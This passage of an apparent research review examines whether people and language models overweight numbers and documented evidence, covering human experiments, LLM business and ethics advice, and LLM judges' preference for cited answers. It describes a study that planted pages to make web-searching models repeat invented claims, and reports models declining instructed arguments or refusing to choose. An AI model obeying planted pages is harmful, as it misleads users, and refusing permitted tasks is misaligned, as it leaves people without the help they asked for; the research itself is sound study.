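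There are reasons to think *p* is far from one half. Chang and colleagues note that a cancer patient can get a figure for expected survival more readily than for quality of life, that salary and paid leave come as numbers while a company's culture does not, and that an organization's diversity is easier to count than its inclusion. But their materials also include softer goods that already have scores, such as hotel ratings and a charity's culture. They did not count how often each sort of good appears as a number in ordinary decisions. The case for accumulation depends on that count, and on the pattern lasting. If every attribute acquired a score, the promotion experiment suggests that this bias would mostly disappear, though the scores might create the problems described by Goodhart's law.

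The experiments closely test whether people give too much weight to measurement, since both groups had equivalent information. They are less like the clinic manager's choice, because each hotel had a price and a rating, whereas the manager has a figure for the reminder service but none for the receptionist.

### Advice from a risk score

Governments use risk assessment algorithms to put a number on the same consideration in case after case. These algorithms predict the chance of a bad outcome, such as a defendant committing a crime before trial, and an official sees the prediction before deciding. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, tested how such predictions affect decisions about pretrial release and lending. According to the abstract of a talk at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS,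 *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, participants who saw the risk assessments became more risk-averse, and their decisions showed additional bias. The trade publication Government Technology reported that judges may therefore change their priorities without being aware of it.

A judge deciding on release has to weigh risk against the defendant's liberty, job and family, and only the risk has a score. Quantification fixation would predict greater risk aversion in this case. Unlike in the hotel experiment, the number is always on risk, so *p*, as defined above, is close to 1 and the shifts would accumulate across cases and courts. This is the closest the human evidence comes to showing a common direction.

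Risk scores allow a less clean comparison than the hotel experiment, because a score gives the decision-maker new information as well as a number. A person who learns that a defendant is riskier than he looked has good reason to be more cautious. The score may also come with a recommendation. Albright could separate the effects of the score and the recommendation in Kentucky bail decisions from 2011 to 2013, because the recommendations changed while the predictions that judges received stayed the same. The recommendations had an effect of their own. Some of the apparent effect of a number may therefore be deference to advice, which would be just as strong if the advice were to keep the receptionist.

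These experiments used risk scores. A language model gives its advice mostly in prose that mixes numbers and words, and it can explain its advice and answer questions, so the size of the effect could be quite different.

### Choosing after giving reasons

A merit can be documented without a number if someone can write it down as a reason. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, studied how having to give reasons affects people's choices. In the better-known of their two studies, 49 students rated five strawberry jams, and some of them first wrote down why they liked or disliked each one. According to the MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, the ratings of students who wrote no reasons correlated with expert rankings at 0.55, compared with 0.11 for those who did.

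The other study, in which 243 students chose college courses, is closer to how institutions decide. Some students analysed their reasons, and others rated every attribute of every course, roughly as a scoring sheet requires. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion than the control group's did. Wilson and Schooler suggest that analysing reasons draws attention to poor criteria, while rating every attribute makes the options look more alike.

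In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (1993), Wilson, Lisle and colleagues judged choices by people's own later satisfaction, because experts' tastes may differ from other people's. They let 43 women choose a free poster. Of the 21 who had not analysed their reasons, 20 took a Monet or a Van Gogh. Of the 22 who had, 14 did, and the rest took a humorous poster, such as a cat on a rope. About three weeks later, the women who had analysed their reasons were less satisfied. The researchers' explanation is that people focus on features that are "easy to verbalize". Someone who likes a Monet, for example, may find it easiest to say that a haystack is a dull subject.

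The sample is small, and the result depends on the choices of about seven people. The jam study is also limited, because most participants tasted all five jams before writing anything and so had to explain their reactions from memory. According to the MIT Press Reader, five people in an early version wrote their reasons right after tasting each jam and agreed more closely with the experts, but that is too few people to show much.

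Later work mostly limits the finding rather than overturning it. McMackin and Slovic (2000), in *When does explicit justification impair decision making?*, found that reasoning explicitly made judgements worse on an intuitive task and better on an analytic one. In *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* (2017), having to justify a judgement only lowered people's confidence in it. That experiment tested the effect of accountability for a judgement rather than reflection on a preference, so it isn't a failed replication of the jam study. The failed replications that the MIT Press Reader describes, including one with almost 400 people, tested the separate claim that people choose better after a distraction because they go on thinking unconsciously.

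*When giving reasons leads to worse decisions* (Mind Hacks, 2013) connects such findings with a world that relies on "justification and measurement of everything". The experiments don't establish that connection, because merits that are easy to state aren't always easy to measure, and the humorous posters were hardly the more measurable choice. The experiments do give some human precedent for the idea that a model's written reasoning could favour merits that are easy to state.

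### From people to language models

The human results apply most directly to the person reading the advice. Even if a model doesn't favour measurable options and accurately gives the clinic manager both the vendor's percentages and a description of the receptionist's work, she will give the percentages too much weight if she resembles Chang's participants. Chicago Booth, the business school where one of the researchers works, suggests that a doctor or anyone else presenting such a choice should stress how large the unquantified benefit is. That is sensible, but Chang and colleagues still list it as an open question whether making words easier to compare would reduce the effect.

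Developers also use people's ratings of answers in training, and a mild preference among raters could become a strong one in a model. If raters comparing two otherwise equal answers prefer the one with a figure 55 per cent of the time, a reward model that reproduces this preference under the commonly used formula scores that answer higher by ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20. Training then typically maximizes the score minus a penalty, of strength β, for departing from the model's earlier behaviour. If the model used to give the two answers equally often, the odds in favour of the one with the figure become exp(0.20/β) to 1. The model then gives that answer 55 per cent of the time at β = 1, matching the raters, and 88 per cent of the time at β = 0.1.

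This calculation assumes that raters respond to a figure in an answer as Chang's participants responded to a figure about a hotel, which none of these experiments tested. Raters judge whole answers, often against instructions, and may care more about accuracy or tone. Even if they do respond the same way, the model would learn the same habit of favouring whatever happens to have the number.

The link through training text is weaker still. Chang's participants revealed their bias by clicking on a hotel, whereas a model's training text contains what people write. There is also no reason to assume that 75/100 is easier for a model to process than 51/68, as it is for a person. Because of that difference, running the same experiment on language models could help test whether they learned the bias by imitating people. If they did, awkward fractions should weaken their preference for the numbered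 attribute too. If the preference stays just as strong, its cause is probably something other than imitation.

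## Experiments that ask language models for advice

Experiments on people kept the facts the same and changed their format. Most experiments on models' advice instead present a choice to a model many times and record which option it chooses. This shows whether the model leans toward measurable, documentable or standardized options, but it reveals little about how much weight the model gives to figures, because usually neither option includes any.

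### Seven business choices

Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, asked seven models about seven common business choices. One was whether a company should compete by offering something distinctive (differentiation) or by selling a standard product cheaply (commoditization). Another was whether it should use AI to support its workers (augmentation) or to take over their tasks (automation). According to the University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Strategy Consulting*, the researchers varied the company, from start-up to conglomerate, and the prompt, sometimes asking an open question and sometimes asking for pros and cons. Rogelberg (2026), in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*, reports 15,000 simulations in total and lists GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok among the models.

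The researchers reasoned that the answers would vary if the advice depended on the details of each company. On most of the choices, the models usually took the same side whatever the company. Rewording the question or adding detail changed little.

The table sets these answers beside the more legible pole of each choice, though which pole that is remains a judgement.

| Choice | More legible pole | Models' answer |
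|---|---|---|
| Differentiation or commoditization | Commoditization, since anyone can compare unit costs and prices | Differentiation, in almost all models |
| Augmentation or automation | Automation, since hours saved are easy to count | Augmentation, nearly always |
| Long term or short term | Short term, since results arrive within a reporting period | Long term |
| Exploration (seeking new business) or exploitation (getting more from existing business) | Exploitation, since existing business has a record | Split: ChatGPT tended toward exploration, other models toward exploitation |
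| Centralization or decentralization | Centralization, since one office keeps one set of records | No tilt among the main findings |
| Radical or incremental change | Incremental, since a small change has a baseline | No tilt among the main findings |
| Competition or collaboration | Unclear: market share is easy to count, but a partnership leaves contracts | No tilt among the main findings |

The models took the less legible side in all three choices with a clear result. They may also have leaned toward collaboration and decentralization in two others, since the University of Duisburg-Essen lists "collaboration" among the words with good associations in business writing and "hierarchy" among those with bad ones. However, this is an explanation of the findings, not a measurement.

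These results count against the idea that the models' quirks all favour measurable, documentable and standardized options. A defender of the idea could relabel the choices, for instance by arguing that a long-term strategy is a written plan while short-term measures are improvised, so a fair replication would need independent judges to classify the options first. A better defence is that the bias lies in how an adviser weighs evidence. A model that picks "long term" over "short term" in the abstract has no figures to overweight, but it might still pick the reminder service over the receptionist because of the vendor's percentages.

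Another explanation for the pattern, from Romasanta and colleagues, is that models pick what sounds good. Business writing praises differentiation and augmentation, while "commoditization" sounds like failure, and models absorb these associations from their training text. This explanation fits the three clear results better than legibility does. A researcher could test it by keeping the strategy the same and changing its name. "Sell a reliable product at the lowest price in the market" describes much the same plan as "commoditize", without the bad associations. If models then choose it more often, wording accounts for at least part of the tilt.

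That explanation can also be too flexible, because almost any option the models favour sounds good in hindsight. A stricter test would have people who don't know the models' answers rate how attractive each term sounds, then check whether the ratings predict the models' choices.

#### Does a uniform answer show a bias?

Uniform answers are weaker evidence of bias than they look, because an adviser with a mild and accurate prior can give the same answer nearly every time. Suppose differentiation is the better strategy for 60 per cent of companies, so the odds in its favour are 1.5 to 1. If a company's description raises the odds of cost leadership by a factor of 1.3, the odds still favour differentiation, at 1.5/1.3 = 1.15 to 1. An adviser that gives its best guess will recommend differentiation to this company, and to every other whose description shifts the odds towards cost leadership by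 less than a factor of 1.5. An experiment can show bias only if its descriptions are strong enough that a good strategist would recommend cost leadership instead.

*Strategy Trendslop as Parasitic Spontaneous Order*, a small, self-published pilot replication, suggests that strong descriptions of the organization do matter. It tested GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four of the choices, using three versions of the prompt and ten runs for each combination, or 240 in all. When GPT-4o received specific details about the organization, its advice reversed completely, and the share of answers that the pilot classes as direct rose from 72 to 98 per cent. This conflicts with the larger study's finding that context has limited effect, possibly because the pilot's descriptions were more pointed. However, ten runs per combination are few, and both models predate the current generation.

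In some runs, the pilot also instructed the models to argue for the less fashionable side. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed to comply in 75 per cent of these runs and GPT-4o in 27.5 per cent. The contrast was greatest on competition and collaboration, where Claude kept its collaborative framing even when told to argue for aggressive competition. The pilot attributes this to values Claude acquired through reinforcement learning, but did not test that explanation. If it is right, some of the apparent preference for fashionable options may come from what developers reward, and a preference for cooperation has little to do with whether cooperation can be measured.

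When the models could answer freely, they often recommended both options, such as differentiation together with low cost. Forcing a choice also hides these answers, which a real client would see. Rogelberg reports that ChatGPT sometimes refused to pick one option even when asked. Such an answer is of little help to a manager with money for only one, and a study that counts only A or B cannot show how she would use it.

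### Reporting a colleague who may be impaired

The business choices are mostly about what a company should aim for. A study by researchers at the business school INSEAD is more relevant to documentation, because one of its options leaves an official record. INSEAD Knowledge's *How Your Choice of AI Shapes Your Decisions* describes how they made eight models choose between handling a colleague's signs of possible impairment informally and escalating the matter through institutional channels. The researchers set the dilemma in jobs where mistakes could be serious, in healthcare, aviation, finance, law, IT, construction and public transit, and varied the risk, the evidence and the duty to report.

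Escalation produces a formal report that a distant manager or regulator can check, unlike an informal conversation. If models favoured options that leave a record, they should escalate readily, and more readily when a rule requires it.

Mistral, in its standard mode, never recommended formal escalation, even where patients or passengers might be in danger. Gemini moved sharply toward formal intervention as the risk rose. ChatGPT gave the longest and most structured answers and grounded them in policy and established process. DeepSeek's answers read like a compliance officer's and often mentioned liability, accountability and fitness for duty.

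The answers from ChatGPT and DeepSeek show that a model can use the language of documentation whatever it recommends. It may cite policy to justify a decision it would have reached anyway. A study that counted words like "policy" and "accountability" would find a strong lean in DeepSeek, but it would have to examine the recommendations to tell whether DeepSeek advises formal procedures more often than the facts warrant.

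Once the level of risk was clear, adding an explicit duty to report made no material difference. The chance of physical harm raised escalation most, and aviation and healthcare produced much more escalation than finance or law, even where the consequences for the organization were just as serious. The researchers conclude that the models are "harm-sensitive rather than rule-following". This is evidence against a lean toward documented rules. It suggests the opposite error, since an unbiased adviser would usually give some weight to a legal duty to report.

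The effect may be missing simply because the models already escalated so often in the riskiest scenarios that a rule could add little. They may also have assumed that pilots' and doctors' colleagues have such a duty, so the extra sentence gave them no new information. A scenario with moderate risk and an occupation that has no customary duty would avoid both problems. The INSEAD article gives no escalation rates or sample sizes, so readers can't judge how close the models were to always escalating.

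The results also changed with the model's settings. In a high-stakes aviation scenario, Mistral advised handling the problem informally, but it advised escalating immediately when the researchers switched it to a mode in which it reasons before answering. Gemini shifted in a similar way in some contexts. This could be because written reasoning favours the option that is easier to defend on paper, or because reasoning gives a model more chance to consider a plane crash. Comparing the two modes in a scenario where nobody could be hurt would separate these explanations, because only the first would still predict more escalation.

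### A lean toward artificial intelligence

Neither the business study nor the INSEAD study has a correct answer to compare with the models' advice. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) provides one for a different bias, the tendency to overrate AI.

Trabelsi and colleagues began by asking 11 models open questions, such as "What are the top 5 investment sectors right now?" AI appeared in 75 per cent of the resulting lists, usually in first place. It was in nearly every list of start-up ideas and fields of study, but in only 41 per cent of the investment lists. Since nobody can say how often AI ought to appear, they call this prominence rather than bias. They also note that asking for the "top" or "best" option "right now" may itself make models more likely to mention AI.

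The researchers took their benchmark from the pay records that US employers file with the government when they apply to hire foreign workers. They matched AI jobs with other jobs on year, occupation, state, industry, full-time status and wage level, and asked each model to estimate the salaries. The models overestimated salaries for AI jobs by 11.0 per cent and salaries for the other jobs by 3.5 per cent. In 495 pairs, they then swapped the job titles and left every other detail unchanged. Giving a job the AI title raised the estimate by 10.2 per cent, although the AI jobs in these pairs paid only 2.7 per cent more. The excess is about 7 per cent (1.102/1.027 − 1).

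The pay experiment measures a lean towards AI directly, but it relies on records of the prevailing wage, the standard pay for such a job, which isn't necessarily what the employer offers. If companies pay AI specialists further above that standard than they pay others, part of the excess in the models' estimates is accurate. That problem doesn't affect the last experiment, in which models estimated how many degrees and other credentials university and college programmes awarded in a year. Relative to the recorded counts, the estimates were 28 per cent higher for AI programmes than for matched computing programmes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 13 to 46. All 11 models overrated AI in both experiments.

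A preference for measurable or documentable options does not obviously explain any of these results. A job called "machine learning engineer" is no easier to measure or document than one called "software engineer" when the records contain the same details about both. Even if models favour AI because it makes the world more measurable, that would hardly lead them to overestimate how many people graduate in it. Trabelsi and colleagues suggest other causes, such as public enthusiasm for AI in the training text and instructions that tell the models they are AI assistants.

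The result fits the idea that models pick what sounds good. In the business study, models almost always chose to support workers with AI rather than replace them, whereas a model that simply favoured AI might be expected to favour automation. Business writing often praises both AI and augmentation. However, Trabelsi and colleagues switched off or minimized reasoning wherever they could, and INSEAD's results give some reason to wonder whether the bias would be the same with it on.

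### Choosing between two lives

If models overweight numbers, they might do so when choosing between lives that differ in income. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave Americans and GPT-5.4 the same pairs of life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. Each story described work, family, friends and death in a few paragraphs. The researchers randomly varied two numbers, the person's household income and age at death, and whether the story included a sentence about hardship at work. They told GPT-5.4 to respond as an American adult would, and had it answer either directly or after reasoning.

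The paper reports how strongly the model's choices responded to each attribute, relative to people's. For income, the ratio was 1.27 when the model answered directly and 0.89 when it reasoned first. Much of the apparent extra weight on income in the direct answers could come from people answering less consistently. From repeated questions, the researchers estimate that people chose at random 30.1 per cent of the time, compared with 8.8 per cent for the model's direct answers and 6.4 per cent after reasoning. Someone who answers at random a fraction ν of the time shows only 1 − ν of their true response to an attribute, so the direct ratios can be corrected by multiplying them by (1 − 0.301)/(1 − 0.088) = 0.77, and the ratios after reasoning by 0.75.

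| Attribute | How the story gives it | Direct answers: reported, then corrected | After reasoning: reported, then corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Number | 1.27, then 1.0 | 0.89, then 0.7 |
| Age at death | Number | 1.84, then 1.4 | 2.02, then 1.5 |
| Hardship at work | Sentence | 0.87, then 0.7 | 1.56, then 1.2 |

After the correction, GPT-5.4 gave income about as much weight as people did when it answered directly, and less when it reasoned first. It gave age at death, the other number, more weight than people did. Compared with people, its direct answers also favoured both numbers over the sentence about hardship. But after reasoning it favoured hardship over income, again compared with people, which a general preference for numbers would not predict. The estimates for people are uncertain, particularly for hardship.

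Abdel Haq and colleagues also compared how much the model and people valued what each story described in words, such as marriages, careers and friendships, apart from the attributes the researchers had varied. They expressed these values in units of income. If the model cared more about income than people do, relative to the rest of a life, it would put a lower value on the differences between stories, and the slope between the two sets of valuations would be below 1. The slope was 1.00 when the model answered directly and 1.28 when it reasoned first, and neither differed significantly from 1.

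The study shows no extra weight on income compared with people, but it does not test quantification fixation. Income always appeared as a number, so the results can't show how the model would have responded to "a comfortable salary". Chang's experiments also suggest that people themselves give figures too much weight, and a model that matched them perfectly would share that bias.

### How to test quantification fixation in a model

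Nobody seems to have published a version of Chang's experiment with language models in place of people. The closest work varies format in other ways. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024) compares stakes on a numeric scale with stakes on a verbal one. For Cohere's Command R+, each step up the numeric scale multiplied the odds of a particular choice by 0.23, while each step up the verbal scale multiplied them by 0.58. The model responded more strongly per step to numbers, but a step may not mean the same on both scales. The study also never swapped which side of the trade-off had the number. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) gave 20 models risky choices, either as explicit descriptions or as lists of past outcomes, which sets a precedent for changing only the presentation.

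The human effect may not carry over to language models. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) reports that models don't shift weight between the features of a choice in the way people do. But *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which AI agents responded much more strongly than people to small cues in how options appear. An experiment could therefore find no effect of numbers or a very large one.

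The clinic can serve as an example. Suppose an inspector has scored two ways of reducing missed appointments, each out of 100. Text reminders score 90 for attendance and 70 for patients' trust, and calls from the receptionist score 70 and 90. The prompt includes a key in which "very good" means 90 and "good" means 70. Each run uses one of four versions, chosen at random:

| Version | Attendance: reminders, calls | Trust: reminders, calls |
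|---|---|---|
| Number on attendance | 90, 70 | good, very good |
| Number on trust | very good, good | 70, 90 |
| All numbers | 90, 70 | 70, 90 |
| All words | very good, good | good, very good |

The key gives all four versions the same information, so an adviser without the bias would give the same advice in each. If the model recommends reminders in a share *s*₁ of runs when the number is on attendance and *s*₂ when it is on trust, the number shifts its choices by *d* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂)/2 on average, which can be compared with the 9.3 points for the hotels. The versions with matching formats show what the model recommends when the format favours neither attribute, and whether a number has more effect on one attribute than on the other.

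#### Keeping the choice close

The effect can be hard to see when a model already strongly prefers one option. Suppose that moving the number from trust to attendance raises the log-odds of recommending reminders by 1. If the log-odds rise from −0.5 to 0.5, the share of runs that recommend reminders goes from 38 to 62 per cent. If they rise from 3 to 4, the share goes only from 95 to 98 per cent.

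The experimenter can avoid this by adding a price. The price is a number in every version, so its format can't explain a difference between them. The experimenter raises the price of the reminders in steps until the model switches to the calls. If it switches at £9,000 a year when attendance is given as a number and at £6,000 when trust is, moving the number changes the switching price by £3,000. An amount in pounds is also easier for a clinic manager to interpret than a percentage of runs.

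#### Matching the words to the numbers

Without a key that maps phrases to numbers, a model might read "very good" as 80 when the experimenter meant a higher score. It would then be right to give the attribute described in words less credit, and the experimenter would mistake a difference in meaning for a bias. Before the main experiment, the experimenter should therefore ask each model to translate every phrase into a number several times, in separate conversations, and keep only the phrases it reads consistently and as intended. Models may read phrases differently, so each may need its own list.

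*Words or Numbers?* (2025), a study of people, compared numerical and verbal descriptions of a likelihood and weighted the data to remove mistranslations. Verbal descriptions still lowered the prices that participants put on uncertain prospects, significantly so at two of the five levels of likelihood. Checking for mistranslation matters but may not be enough, because people can understand a phrase correctly and still treat it differently from a number.

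Even a well-matched phrase is a little vaguer than an exact score, so it should get a little less weight under the benchmark for unbiased advice. If the scores of such services have a standard deviation of 20 and the model's reading of a phrase is typically off by 5, the phrase should get 94 per cent of the weight of an exact score. That would justify only a small shift. A large shift, or any shift that persists when the prompt includes the key, would point to a bias.

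#### Other sources of error

The order of the options should be balanced. When GPT-5.4 chose between life stories without reasoning first, order affected its choices about five times as strongly as it affected people's, and in the opposite direction. When it reasoned first, the effect was 1.7 times as strong as in people and in the same direction. Half the runs should put reminders first, and a separate random draw should decide which attribute appears first.

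Each run also needs a new conversation. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* found that models chose the premium option 49 per cent of the time when none of the eight preceding examples concerned a choice made for pleasure, and 74 per cent when all eight did. Earlier questions about clinics left in the conversation could have a similar effect.

Models may react to any small cue, so the experiment needs a control in which one attribute stands out only through uninformative formatting, such as bold type. If bold type shifts choices as much as a number does, the effect comes from drawing attention to an attribute, not from numbers in particular. Some runs could use awkward fractions, as Chang and colleagues did with the park proposals, to test whether ease of comparison affects a model's choices.

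Experiments should test several models, with and without reasoning, and report the results for each model. Asking one question a thousand times gives a precise answer about that question alone, so most of the effort should go into varying the scenarios. When answers are split almost evenly, detecting a 5-percentage-point gap between two versions takes about 1,600 independent answers per version, at the usual 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power. A gap as large as the one in the hotel experiment would take about 110 per version.

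#### From quantification fixation to the clinic manager

A positive result would not show what a model does with the manager's actual problem, in which only the reminders come with figures. A further experiment should therefore give the model the vendor's percentages for the reminders and the manager's description of the receptionist. In half the runs, the manager would add that she guesses the receptionist prevents "about 20" missed appointments a month. In the other half, she would say "quite a few", which the model had already translated as about 20. The guess is no better supported than the description. If the model recommends the receptionist much more often when given the number, it is responding to the presence of a figure.

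An adviser can also favour legible evidence in the questions it asks before deciding. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) offers a method for studying this. A model sees two options and the names of seven information cards in random order, opens a limited number of cards, and then picks an option. In the clinic example, some cards could hold statistics and others accounts from patients and staff, with the useful facts divided evenly between them. A model that kept opening the statistics would never learn which patients need a lift, even if its final choice was a fair reading of the cards it had opened.

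## Experiments on what language models reward when they read and grade

A model that searches the web before answering is in much the same position as one opening information cards, because it picks a few pages out of many and bases its advice on them.

Developers also use LLM judges, language models that grade or compare answers, to choose between versions of a system and to label the examples used to train reward models. A judge's preferences can therefore pass into the next model. Reading and grading differ from advising, though, so a preference for pages or answers containing numbers would be evidence of a tendency related to a legibility lean, not of the lean itself.

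### Which pages a searching model uses

Consultants now advise website owners on how to get AI search engines to cite them, a practice called generative engine optimization. Aggarwal and colleagues introduced the term in a paper first released in 2023. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, describes their main test, in which GPT-3.5-turbo answered 10,000 queries using the top five Google results for each. The researchers rewrote one of the five pages and measured how much of the answer drew on it, giving extra weight to text near the top of the answer. An unedited page had a share of 19.3 per cent. Adding statistics raised the share to 25.2 per cent, but adding quotations raised it more, to 27.2 per cent.

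That model is now several generations old. The experiment gave it the page directly, so the results can't show whether a search would have found the page. The researchers also didn't strictly require the added statistics to be true. Martinez warns that a fabricated statistic may get a page used more often while making the answer less reliable.

Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, also examined the search step. They studied how someone could plant false claims on topics that hardly any web pages cover. To decide how to write their planted pages, they first tested which features of ordinary pages are associated with being picked by ChatGPT. They used 282 questions from BrowseComp, a set of hard questions that require web searches, each with a list of pages that help to answer it. ChatGPT's logs recorded which pages it retrieved and which of those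 it cited. The researchers had ChatGPT mark each page for 15 features, then estimated an odds ratio for each feature with the others held equal. An odds ratio of 2 means that a page with the feature has twice the odds of being picked.

| Feature of the page | Odds ratio for retrieval | Odds ratio for citation |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate technical terms | 2.26 | 1.71 |
| A statistic near the top | 2.11 | 1.17 |
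| Citations of other sources | 1.34 | 1.22 |
| Clear provenance (author, organization, date) | 0.88 | 0.91 (n.s.) |
| Quotation from an expert | 0.87 | 0.89 (n.s.) |
| Explanations in plain language | 0.94 (n.s.) | 0.53 |
| Fluent prose | 0.67 | 0.58 |

The mark "n.s." means that the ratio does not differ significantly from 1. If a page without a statistic has a 10 per cent chance of being retrieved, an odds ratio of 2.11 means that a similar page with a statistic has a 19 per cent chance. The effect on citation is much smaller. About 2.4 per cent of the retrieved pages in the analysis were cited. At that rate, an odds ratio of 1.17 raises the chance of citation to 2.8 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for this ratio runs from 1.03 to 1.34, which is weak evidence of an effect in an analysis of 15 features.

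Features connected with documentation have mixed associations with retrieval. Pages that cite other sources have higher odds of being retrieved, but pages that clearly state who wrote them and when have slightly lower odds, although a distant reader would need that information to check them.

Even the result for statistics may not reflect a preference for numbers. The researchers counted dates and sums of money as statistics, as well as percentages, and BrowseComp's questions often depend on such details. The paper's example asks about a football match with a particular number of yellow cards and substitutions, and a page that lists them is more useful for answering it.

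Guerra and colleagues then published one page on each of 56 invented topics. They gave 46 pages a bundle of five features, including statistics and citations, and left it out of the other ten. ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro used or linked to the planted page in 31 per cent of 504 answers. The bundle made no detectable difference, and the analysis rules out a twofold effect on the odds but not a smaller one. Where the page was hosted mattered far more, and no answer used a page from a new site that nobody had submitted to a search engine. A planted page has few rivals on a topic with almost no other pages, so the test reveals little about whether a page with figures would beat an equally relevant page without them.

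#### Comparing pages of the same website

Comparing pages from different websites can mislead because a popular website gets cited for many reasons. In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) therefore compared pages only with others on the same website. Over 90 days, they collected 158,099 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity to commercial questions, mostly about home internet service in the United States.

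Across websites, all the features that consultants recommend were associated with more citations. The difference was 18.1 per cent for pages with a block of frequently asked questions and 20.9 per cent for pages with a summary box, but neither was significant within websites. The most-cited websites simply use these features more, with question blocks on 43 per cent of their pages, compared with 23 per cent on the least-cited ones.

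Within a website, pages that more closely matched the questions people asked were cited more. A match one standard deviation closer in the best-matching paragraph was associated with 15.5 per cent more citations, and the same improvement in the title with 14.1 per cent more. Length, headings, lists and tables had no reliable effect. On the internet providers' own sites, tables were associated with 12.5 per cent more citations and lists with 18.1 per cent fewer, but neither result passed all five of the study's checks. Together, the page features explained only 2.8 per cent of the variation in ChatGPT's citations between pages of the same website, while whether ChatGPT's own search retrieved the page explained 32 per cent.

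The 14 features that Chen and Koudas measured did not include statistics, so the two studies don't contradict each other about figures. But Chen and Koudas's result is a reason to distrust the odds ratio of 2.11, which comes from comparing pages across websites. Sites that publish many figures, such as sports databases and statistical offices, may do well for other reasons. Repeating the within-website comparison with statistics as a fifteenth feature would settle much of the question.

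Experiments that control what the model reads mostly agree with Chen and Koudas. The largest experiment Martinez reports, by Vishwakarma and colleagues, varied 18 factors over 252,000 trials with six models. Relevance to the query and position in the list of sources most influenced which source the model cited first. Explicit prices and recent dates had some effect, and formatting alone had little. Wan and colleagues gave models conflicting sources and found that a direct answer to the question often influenced the models more than scientific references or a neutral tone did, which is evidence against a strong preference for documented claims.

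Rewriting a page to suit the model can also backfire. In a test that included the search step, edits to the main text made pages about 9 per cent less likely to reach the top 20 results and cut their final citations by 6 per cent.

Even if a model has no preference for figures, relevance matching could skew which sources the clinic manager sees. Someone who asks how to reduce missed appointments uses the vocabulary of reminder vendors and health authorities. A receptionist's account of ringing a patient's daughter may never contain the phrase "missed appointments", so the search may not find it. None of these studies tested this, but an experimenter could rewrite such an account in the vocabulary of the query, without adding figures, and see whether the model then retrieves it.

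### Answers that display their sources

An LLM judge typically compares just two answers, which makes it easier to isolate one feature than when a page competes with thousands of others. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) took 200 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from more than one article. For each question they wrote two answers with the same content, one of which also displayed its sources. The displays included titles, citation markers and repeated passages of evidence, but no new facts. A judge could pick either answer or declare a tie, and a tie was the right verdict.

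GPT-5.5 picked the answer with the display 85.8 per cent of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.9 per cent and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2 per cent. Nearly all the other verdicts were ties. On a set of financial questions the figures were similar, at 83.5, 42.3 and 44.2 per cent.

The researchers also tested parts of the display separately. In the table, the first number is the percentage of comparisons that the answer with the addition won, and the second is the percentage that the plain answer won. The rest were ties.

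| What the researchers added | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full display of sources and evidence | 74.5, 0.2 | 51.5, 0.0 | 46.8, 0.0 |
| Source titles or labels only | 58.8, 0.0 | 28.2, 0.0 | 9.5, 0.0 |
| Evidence text without sources | 0.0, 83.8 | 0.0, 1.2 | 0.0, 16.5 |
| Sentence numbers only | 0.0, 4.5 | 0.0, 0.0 | 1.0, 0.2 |
| Padding of the same kind of length | 0.0, 99.5 | 0.0, 99.8 | 0.0, 92.2 |

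The judges nearly always rejected padded answers, so they were not rewarding length alone. They favoured answers with extra evidence only when the sources were named. This is fairly direct evidence that they prefer answers that look documented.

Whether that preference is an error depends on the reader. Someone who plans to check an answer benefits from knowing where it came from, and Zhao and colleagues accept that some evaluations should reward this. But the judge's task on their benchmark was to compare the substance of the answers, and showing where an answer came from added nothing to its substance.

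Citations decided close comparisons but did not outweigh a clear difference in quality. In another 100 pairs, both answers were correct, but the plain one gave all its reasoning, while the one with citations left out a step. Under ordinary instructions, each of the three judges picked the plain answer at least 99.5 per cent of the time.

Instructions can remove the preference, but they sometimes make a judge less accurate. When the researchers told the judges to put correctness first and give no credit for citations or formatting, Claude's success rate on the 100 unequal pairs fell from 100 to 71.5 per cent because it declared ties, while GPT-5.5 stayed at 99 per cent. A two-step procedure, in which the judge strips the sources from both answers and then compares what remains, restored success to at least 97 per cent for all three judges but cost more than five times as much.

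A preference that matters only in close comparisons can still have a large effect in training, because training often involves many comparisons between similar answers. If a developer splits the ties evenly and trains a reward model on these verdicts, the odds in favour of the answer with sources are about 13 to 1 for GPT-5.5 (92.9 to 7.1) and about 3 to 1 for Claude. Under the formula used earlier for human raters, with β = 0.5, a model that displayed sources half the time before training would do so 99 per cent of the time after training on GPT-5.5's verdicts, and 90 per cent after training on Claude's.

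#### More sources, or more varied ones

In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) found that judges do not simply reward documentation by favouring answers with more citations. They analysed 12,249 comparisons in which researchers had chosen between two answers to a scientific question, then had four open models judge the same pairs. Their analysis controlled for the length and amount of unique content of each answer.

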